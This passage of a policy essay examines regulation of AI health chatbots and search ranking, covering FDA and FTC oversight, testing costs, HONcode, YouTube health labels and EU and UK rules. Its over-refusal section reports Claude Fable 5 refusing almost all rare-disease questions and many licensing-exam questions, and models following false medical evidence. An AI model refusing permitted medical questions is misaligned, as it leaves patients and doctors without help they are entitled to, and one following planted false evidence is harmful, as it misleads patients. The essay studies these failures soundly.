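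The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive practices, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding that a company broke the law. A harmful medical answer could count as a safety incident, but the reported requests aren't specific to health.

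The FTC could do more about the accuracy of AI health answers if companies advertised it. The agency expects a business to have sound scientific evidence before making a health claim. If a developer advertised a chatbot that "diagnoses as well as a doctor", the FTC could demand the studies supporting that claim. That expectation gives the agency little power over a company that advertises only help with understanding health information.

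### Whether health chatbots escape the rules

Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI wants to "play doctor", it should follow the rules. A doctor who gives advice needs a licence and can lose it. A California clinic that sends patients unreviewed AI messages has to disclose that AI generated them. ChatGPT can discuss the same symptoms with far more people, but OpenAI doesn't need a licence or device approval. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of these chatbots, even if their makers don't market them for health.

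The comparison with doctors isn't exact, because health websites and books don't need a licence either. A chatbot falls between a doctor and a book. Unlike a book, it can respond to one person's age, symptoms and test results, but it can't prescribe a drug or order a scan. The closer an answer comes to telling a particular patient what to do, the stronger the case for treating it like medical advice.

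Business groups reply that strict rules could keep useful products from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access and discourage investment. The Chamber has an obvious interest, since its members include device manufacturers and AI model developers. But it says the framework could be wrong "in either direction", and it supports FDA's idea of sorting products by their independence and the consequences of an error.

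Some evidence suggests that FDA rules already influence what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who works on device regulation, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers focus on uses such as administrative work until the agency clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". This suggests that uncertainty is part of the burden on companies, and that clearer rules could reduce that burden even if they were fairly strict. Sharif Vakili, whose company UpDoc makes AI agents that follow up with patients between visits, wants FDA to lead for a similar reason. He says companies otherwise face a patchwork of regulations, or bad actors and the reactions they provoke.

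Approval costs do favour large firms, but so does the present arrangement. Suppose a surgical clinic offers patients a chatbot that looks at their symptoms and advises whether a wound needs attention. The clinic can't plausibly say that the tool has no medical purpose, so it has to work out whether the FDA would treat the chatbot as a device and whether it would enforce the rules. A patient can ask ChatGPT about the same wound, and OpenAI can point to its disclaimer. The developer that describes its chatbot more narrowly and honestly has the heavier legal burden, even if its chatbot is more accurate.

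### What approval would cost

The full cost of getting a generative AI device through FDA isn't yet known, because the agency hasn't authorised one. For a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, FDA charged a fee of $162,235 in fiscal year 2025, or about $40,600 for a small business. Gathering evidence would probably cost much more, and the amount would depend on what FDA asked for.

Testing a chatbot costs far more per user for a small organization than for a large one. Verifying a limit of one severe error in a thousand answers takes about 3,000 cases. If three physicians each spent an hour on every case at $150 an hour (invented figures), the grading would cost $1.35 million. That is less than half a cent per user for a company with 300 million users, but $270 per patient for a clinic with 5,000 patients. The clinic would almost certainly drop the chatbot.

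Its patients might then ask ChatGPT, or ask nobody. The NOHARM results suggest that asking nobody could be worse than using an imperfect tool. But the calculation assumes a very strict limit. A clinic whose chatbot only reminded patients when to change a dressing would need far less evidence under the risk-based approach that the FDA is considering.

Small developers might also save money by reusing evidence from the company that made the underlying model. FDA has suggested that model makers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their systems, which device developers could then cite with permission. The saving would be limited because submitting a file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each developer would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. A clinic would also need a way to find out when the maker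 had changed the model, and might have to repeat its tests each time.

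## Ways to enforce a standard and spare legitimate providers

In a hypothetical example, a search engine tests 10,000 health sites, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 are sound. The test classifies 90% of each group correctly, so the search engine demotes 900 harmful sites and 900 sound ones. Half of the demoted sites are therefore sound.

The test is equally accurate on both groups, but there are nine times as many sound sites, so even a modest error rate demotes many of them. The problem gets worse when harmful sites are rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 were harmful, the same test would demote 90 of them along with 990 sound sites.

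The search engine could improve the test or let owners appeal. In the table, the better test clears 99% of sound sites. The appeal option keeps the original test, and reviewers then restore 80% of the sound sites that failed it and 5% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful sites demoted | Sound sites demoted | Sound share of all demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Better test | 900 | 90 | 9% |
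| Original test with appeals | 855 | 180 | 17% |

The better test spares more sound sites than the appeal does, and it puts no harmful site back. But a test that clears 99% of sound sites would be hard to achieve, and nobody outside Google knows the rate for any core update. The appeal only works if owners use it. If half of the sound sites appealed, 540 would stay demoted. Sellers of fake cures might well appeal more often than doctors who run a site in their spare time. Reviewers would have up to 1,800 cases to read, and a charity could lose months of visitors while it waited.

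The same arithmetic applies to individual AI answers, where a false positive means withholding a sound answer (over-refusal). In the earlier invented example of 1,000 answers, a check with the original test's error rates withheld 45 harmful answers and 95 sound ones.

A parent with a feverish child at 2 a.m. can't wait for an appeal, but the company could run a slower second check on each withheld answer before the parent sees a refusal. If that check did as well as the human reviewers of sites, the company would still withhold only 19 sound answers and would release about two of the 45 harmful ones. The second check would do much worse if it made the same mistakes as the first, which is likely if one model does both.

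### Over-refusal of health questions

Most current models rarely refuse a health question outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, mainly because of higher rates in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%).

These figures are a lower limit on over-refusal because *HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained nothing substantive. A reply that gave one general fact about chest infections and told the person to see a doctor would count as an answer.

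*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, and 18 of the models never refused. The other two were both from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 refused ten times, mostly on questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from people writing as clinicians, and Claude Fable 5 refused three times.

Fable 5 did far worse on other tests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. The model refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble those in American medical licensing exams. On RareBench, which gives a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any of the written tests.

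Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. Fable 5 failed to give the right answer to 258 MedQA questions, and the other three models all got 215 of those right. When Fable 5 did answer, it was right 96.6% of the time, at least as often as the others.

Anthropic describes a filter on Fable 5 for biology and chemistry content that could help someone cause deliberate harm, such as by designing a pathogen. Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell whether this filter caused the model's refusals. If it did, it blocked cases well outside its purpose, including phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder. The model also answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third.

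The team then reworded the RareBench questions to remove the instruction to act as a clinical support system. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115. The paper reports that refusals were most common for inherited metabolic disorders in children and least common for autoimmune diseases in adults. It attributes this breakdown to the first run, which used the original wording, but the percentages add up to the 1,011 refusals in the second run. In the first run, the model refused almost every question, whatever the disease.

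These were all benchmark questions, sent once each through Anthropic's developer API, so they don't show how often Fable 5 refused real patients. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which may behave differently. But the results are the best available evidence of how a filter can affect a single subject. Anthropic had reported that its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the average could easily be that low even if Fable 5 refused almost every question about rare diseases.

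Models also make the opposite error. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence to test whether they would follow it. The evidence often misled them, and a sample of 1,600 answers contained no refusals, even to potentially hazardous questions. A regulator who looked only at how rarely models refuse would have missed this problem.

A fair test would therefore include both questions that a system should answer and questions that it shouldn't. *CLINIC* (2025) uses a language model to write the first kind: medically safe questions that contain alarming words, such as one about killing bacteria or one asking for the definition of a lethal dose of morphine. A filter that reacts only to the words will refuse them.

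### HONcode and its closure

Certifying publishers in advance is an older idea than grading answers. The Health On the Net Foundation, a non-profit in Geneva, began certifying health sites under HONcode in 1996. HONcode's eight principles included requirements that a site state its authors' qualifications, cite and date its information, back up its claims, disclose its funding and separate advertising from editorial content. Two of the criteria in the audit of AI Overviews came from HONcode.

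HONcode certification was voluntary. According to *Evolution of health web certification through the HONcode experience* (Boyer, Baujard and Geissbuhler, 2011), a site's owner applied, and the foundation's staff examined the site and told the owner what was missing. Once the owner had fixed it, the site received a seal for a year. Staff reviewed each site annually and warned owners before withdrawing a seal. Readers could complain about a certified site, and the foundation dealt with complaints within two weeks.

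This is much better treatment than the owners of demoted sites got from Google. A doctor whose site failed would have learned exactly which lines to add. Certification also seems to have been cheap for publishers. In France, it cost them nothing because the foundation and the national health authority, HAS, paid for it. By November 2008, 552 French sites had the seal, and a quarter of them belonged to professional organisations, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *552 sites santé certifiés*. Worldwide, more than 7,400 sites had it by the end of 2010.

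Boyer and colleagues report that 89% of a sample of certified French sites met all of the code's eight principles six to eight months after certification, compared with 0.6% of similar sites that had never applied. The gap is less impressive because the foundation had told the certified sites what to change, while the others may never have heard of the code. Still, it shows that site owners will add disclosures if someone tells them which ones to add.

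The foundation never said the seal meant that a site was accurate. *The Health On the Net Code of Conduct* (Boyer, Baujard and colleagues, 1999) says that the code does not intend to "rate or assess the quality of information". The French government took the same view in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 273* (2011), which says that certification doesn't concern a site's content.

*Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* (Ling, de Pieri and colleagues, 2024) checked 20 sites about statins, the cholesterol drugs, against a list of points from medical guidelines. The eight sites with the seal averaged 16 out of 40, and the other 12 averaged 13.25. With so few sites, the gap could easily be chance. No site contradicted anything on the list, so the low scores came from omissions. Wikipedia, which had no seal, scored highest, with 23.

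Other studies had mixed results. *Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis* found that certified sites scored better on DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging information about treatments. *The Value of Web-Based Patient Education Materials on Transarterial Chemoembolization*, about a treatment for liver cancer, found that certified sites scored better on disclosure but not significantly better on DISCERN.

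The osteoarthritis study also shows which kinds of sites applied for the seal. It found the seal on 80% of for-profit organisations' sites, 25% of health care providers' sites and none of the professional societies' sites. The study covered only 37 sites on one disease, and French professional bodies evidently did apply. But an AI company that approved only osteoarthritis sources with the seal would have kept most of the for-profit sites in the study and excluded all the professional societies' sites.

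The foundation announced in 2022 that it was closing. HIFA's *Chat GPT (31) Differentiating reliable inforamtion from misinformation (4)*, a post on a health information forum, reproduces its notice that the service would end permanently on 15 December. A former World Health Organization official wrote there that the foundation's director had warned him over a year earlier that it might close for lack of funding. The Australasian Menopause Society, a member for 17 years, says in *HON Affiliation* that it still follows the principles, but no one at the foundation now checks. Any rule that required the seal for citation would have needed a replacement within months.

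### YouTube's health sources and addiction-treatment advertisers

YouTube, which Google owns, labels approved health channels with a panel about the source and displays their videos on a special shelf in relevant searches. At first only institutions such as hospitals, universities and government bodies were eligible. In October 2022 YouTube opened applications to individual doctors, nurses and mental health professionals, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *YouTube Health invites medical professionals to apply for health product features*.

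YouTube now takes applications in ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil. An applicant must hold a clinical licence, which the company LegitScript checks, and agree to a set of principles for sharing health information. A charity can also apply if a licensed professional oversees its videos. The channel must focus on health and have no active strikes for breaking YouTube's rules. It must also have more than 1,500 hours of public viewing in the past year or 1.5 million views of short videos in 90 days. Drug companies, health insurers and device makers can't apply.

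The viewing requirement has nothing to do with medicine. It was higher when applications opened, at 2,000 hours, according to Tubefilter (2022). The current 1,500 hours is not much for a cookery-style channel on healthy eating, but a nurse who makes videos about a disease that affects 5,000 people in her country would need every one of them to watch 18 minutes a year. Accredited hospitals and public health departments in most of these countries don't have to apply, so the burden falls on small providers.

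A decision usually takes one to two months, and approved videos may take two to three months to start appearing. YouTube's rules mention no fee or appeal. YouTube says it reassesses approved channels periodically and that people can report a wrong label by sending feedback tagged "#healthinfo". A licence check is a reasonable way to exclude impostors, but it doesn't stop licensed doctors from giving bad advice. It would also exclude unlicensed researchers whose advice is sound, unless a clinician supervised the channel. YouTube doesn't seem to have published evidence on whether the labelled videos are more accurate.

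A channel that doesn't qualify stays on YouTube and can still appear in ordinary results. The scheme promotes some sources instead of demoting the rest, although a shelf at the top of the page must take some viewers from the videos below it.

Google uses LegitScript for advertising as well. In 2017 Google stopped selling adverts on many American searches for addiction treatment, after reports that brokers were using them to mislead patients. In 2018 it let treatment providers return if LegitScript had certified them. Until then, licensed clinics lost their adverts along with the brokers, the same harm a blanket ban on AI answers would cause. LegitScript charges for this certification and examines a clinic's licences and practices, so applying is more demanding than it is under YouTube's scheme.

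A certification fee is easier to justify for an advert than for a page of advice. A clinic that advertises expects to earn money from it and can treat the fee as a business cost, but a volunteer who writes about living with Crohn's disease can't. There is also little evidence on whether certification led patients to better clinics.

### Google's warning banners

A search engine can also leave the rankings alone and warn the reader. Google did this with a banner saying that the results might not include reliable information on the topic. The banner applied to the whole page of results, so it didn't single out any one publisher.

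Robertson and colleagues rarely found these banners in their 1.4 million searches. The banners appeared on 0.021% of searches in October 2023 (about one in 4,800), on 0.015% in March 2024, and on none by September 2024. The researchers' other data suggest that Google dropped them around August.

The data don't support the explanation that the banner disappeared because results had improved enough to make a warning unnecessary. A third of the searches that had ever triggered the banner did so in both of the first two rounds, and the average quality score of the results for these searches fell from 0.627 to 0.619 after the banner disappeared. For one search about COVID lockdowns, the top result throughout was the same article from the alternative health site Natural News.

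The banners hadn't worked consistently anyway. When Robertson and colleagues repeated 301 of the searches about every four hours, an average of 3.2% of those with a banner no longer had it on the next attempt. Searches restricted to a single website never triggered a banner, even if the site had a quality score of zero. The team trained a model to find results pages similar to those with banners, and it flagged 29 to 58 times as many as Google had.

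A banner's main advantage is that it does little harm to sound publishers. But a warning that appears on one search in several thousand can't help patients much. Its removal also shows how fragile a voluntary safeguard is. Google doesn't seem to have announced the change, and people outside the company know about it only because researchers happened to be counting the banners.

### Reasons and complaints in the European Union

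None of these schemes gives the owner of a demoted site any legal rights. The EU's Digital Services Act does give rights to people who post on platforms. A service that stores users' content must give reasons when it removes or demotes something for being illegal or breaking its terms. Larger platforms must also handle complaints, and users can take a dispute to an outside body.

A doctor can use these rights if YouTube demotes her video for breaking its rules, but probably not if her website falls in Google Search. Google doesn't store the website on her behalf, and the Act doesn't clearly put search engines in the same category as hosting services. Even if it did, Google said there was "nothing wrong" with the pages that fell in August 2018, so it could argue that it hadn't acted against them for breaking any terms. The Act does require the largest search engines to assess and reduce risks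 to public health, but a single website owner can't easily enforce that duty because it is owed to the public as a whole.

The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law for the biggest technology companies, requires Google to rank results fairly and without discrimination, and forbids it to favour its own services over similar ones. The European Commission fined Google €460 million under this law on 23 July 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the decision covers nine services, including flights, hotels, translation and a solitaire game. None of them is a health service, and the finding doesn't cover AI Overviews.

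The decision might help a health publisher if Google launched a rival service and ranked it above the others, but it doesn't help a charity that has fallen below a hospital in search results, because Google owns neither.

### The UK's fair-ranking rules

The United Kingdom has gone further. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company. It imposed the fair-ranking rules on 17 June 2026. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 17 December 2026 to comply, so nobody has yet had a chance to use them.

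The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* covers how Google ranks and presents ordinary results, both in the usual list and inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must therefore choose and order the links in an Overview by objective criteria, without considering whether a publisher advertises with Google or has refused to let Google use its content for AI. The rules don't require the text of the Overview to be accurate. They also apply only to AI features within Google's general search, so they don't cover ChatGPT or other companies' chatbots.

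Google will have to give notice of some ranking changes. If publishers can take specific action to avoid a loss, Google must tell them at least 30 business days ahead. If no such action is possible, but the change may cause large shifts and Google can explain it, the minimum is 15 business days. If Google required every medical page to name its author, the publisher of the invented fever page signed "Maria" would have about six weeks to add two lines.

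It is less clear that a broad core update would qualify. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* exclude "general ranking improvements" and changes that Google can't explain. Google could well have put the August 2018 update in that category. One perverse effect of the exclusion is that publishers get less warning of changes that are harder to explain. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) does cite a recent core update as a change that would probably need notice. However, that update affected only Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, and had a purpose Google could state.

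Google also doesn't have to reveal the proxy signals behind a change to its main ranking criteria. It could tell publishers that it wants more trustworthy medical pages without saying that it looks for an author's name. Google has good reason to withhold the signals, because sellers of fake cures could use them too. But an honest site owner may then know what Google wants and still not know what their page is missing.

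The complaint rights are strongest for sites that a person at Google has penalised for suspected rule-breaking. Their owners can ask Google to reconsider and should normally get a substantive reply within 14 business days. If Google has manually excluded a site from its index, the owner can also use an alternative dispute procedure.

Owners of sites that fall in Google's rankings because of an algorithm can only send feedback, which must concern harm to a UK market. The CMA excludes complaints that are solely about one publisher's position relative to another's. Women on Web would therefore have to argue that Google's change unintentionally distorted a market in which it is active, not just that government services had replaced it. A free teaching site such as Life in the Fast Lane might struggle to name such a market.

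Several businesses had asked for broader rights, including the right to complain about how algorithms apply Google's policies. Google replied that it might then have to log every complaint about every change in ranking. This concern was reasonable, because every change moves some sites down and their owners could all object. The CMA largely accepted Google's argument. It also dropped a proposal that Google should investigate and publish a report when complaints suggested harm to a market, and took on that job itself.

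If at least 50 publishers send feedback on a notifiable change within 30 business days of the end of its rollout, Google must report it to the CMA. Barry Schwartz's survey drew far more replies than that in August 2018, so 50 is achievable for a large update. Getting feedback from 50 British rare-disease charities would be harder. If the CMA sees a possible problem, it will start talks with Google, but it says it won't use them to question the aim of the change.

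The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a companion rule imposed on 3 June, may be more useful to small health publishers. It lets them keep their content out of Google's AI. It also requires Google to attribute content clearly and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with it in AI features. A clinic could then see whether it had lost readers in the ordinary results, the AI Overviews or both.

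### Five designs for AI health answers

Each of the main designs for AI answers deals with a different weakness in the record of health search.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approved source list | Harmful sites that rank beside sound ones | Sound publishers without official status lose citations |
| Direct grading of answers | Credentials that stand in for accuracy | Physicians' time, which small developers can least afford |
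| Withholding by question type | Bad advice on dangerous subjects | Over-refusal, possibly of a whole subject |
| Trial run before launch | Sound sites that fall without anyone counting them | A panel of checked sites and answers |
| Appeals | Owners who get no explanation and no way back | Skilled reviewers, delay and some harmful sites restored |

An approved source list is the easiest to enforce, but the audit of AI Overviews found almost no link between the visible credentials of sources and the quality of answers. A list based on accuracy would be better but would cost far more, and HONcode couldn't fund even a much simpler check. If physicians spent 15 minutes per page on 50 pages from each of HONcode's 7,400 sites, the review would take 92,500 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 51 physicians. The results would start going out of date as soon as the review was finished.

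If regulators want a list anyway, they could copy HONcode's best features, such as free entry and a precise statement of what a site lacks. They could also use the list as YouTube does, to label approved sources without excluding others. A small charity not on the list would lose some prominence but could still appear in the answer.

Grading answers directly avoids the need for a proxy, because graders judge what the patient reads. It also protects publishers indirectly, because an AI company that has to meet a limit on dangerous answers has a reason to cite an obscure charity's page whenever that page is the most accurate. But the charity still isn't guaranteed a citation, since a system could pass by answering from its training alone.

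A public body could spare small developers much of the cost of grading in two ways. It could pay for a shared set of secret test cases, much as the French health authority helped pay for HONcode, and it could test a simple chatbot only on the subjects the chatbot covers. A clinic would still have to fix any problems the test found in its chatbot. Public funding can also end, so the law would need to cover what happens to approved products if it does.

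Withholding answers by question type can go badly wrong even though it looks cautious, as Fable 5's results on rare diseases show. It most hurts people who have few other places to ask. A company can limit the damage by passing a blocked question to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's documentation describes this arrangement for Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of it in any of the 1,945 refusals they logged. On RareBench, Opus 4.8 ranked the correct disease first in 27.4% of cases and in its top ten in 56.8%. That isn't good enough to rely on, but a doctor who is stuck could use a list that includes the right disease more than half the time.

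Google could use a trial run to measure harm to legitimate providers before releasing a ranking change. The search record seems to contain no such measurement. Google already compares old and new rankings before a launch, but this test would also need a panel of small and large health sites whose content physicians had checked. Staff would run the same searches through both versions and count the sound sites that fell sharply.

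The panel need not be very large. If a change would badly demote 1% of sound sites, a random panel of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking five pages on each site, at half an hour a page and $150 an hour, would cost $112,500 (these are invented figures). Google could easily afford that, and it could reuse most of the panel for the next update. Reviewers would also have to read the pages that replaced those of the demoted sites, because patients lose nothing when a better page replaces a sound one.

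An outside body would need to choose the panel and keep it secret. If Google chose it, famous hospitals might fill most of the places, and the trial would provide little information about Maria. If Google knew which sites were on it, engineers could protect those sites and let similar ones fall in the rankings. The UK rules don't require anything like this, and they exempt small tests before launch from the duties on fair ranking.

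In a trial of an AI system, testers would count the sound answers it withheld and the sound sites it dropped from its citations, and report both by subject. A few dozen questions about rare diseases would have exposed Fable 5's refusals in an afternoon. A trial run is therefore probably the most useful of the five for the effort it takes, though it can only find harm to the kinds of provider and question that testers thought to include.

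Appeals would catch some of the rest. They work best when there is a specific decision to dispute, such as a manual removal from an index or a failed test. If a clinic's chatbot lost points for a dose, the clinic could show that the guideline had changed since physicians wrote the rubric, and a successful appeal would correct the test for every other developer too. A publisher that an AI answer didn't cite has no such decision to dispute, and the next person to ask the same question may get different links. Its best evidence would be a long record of the engagement figures that British publishers should soon receive, which could at least show when the citations stopped.
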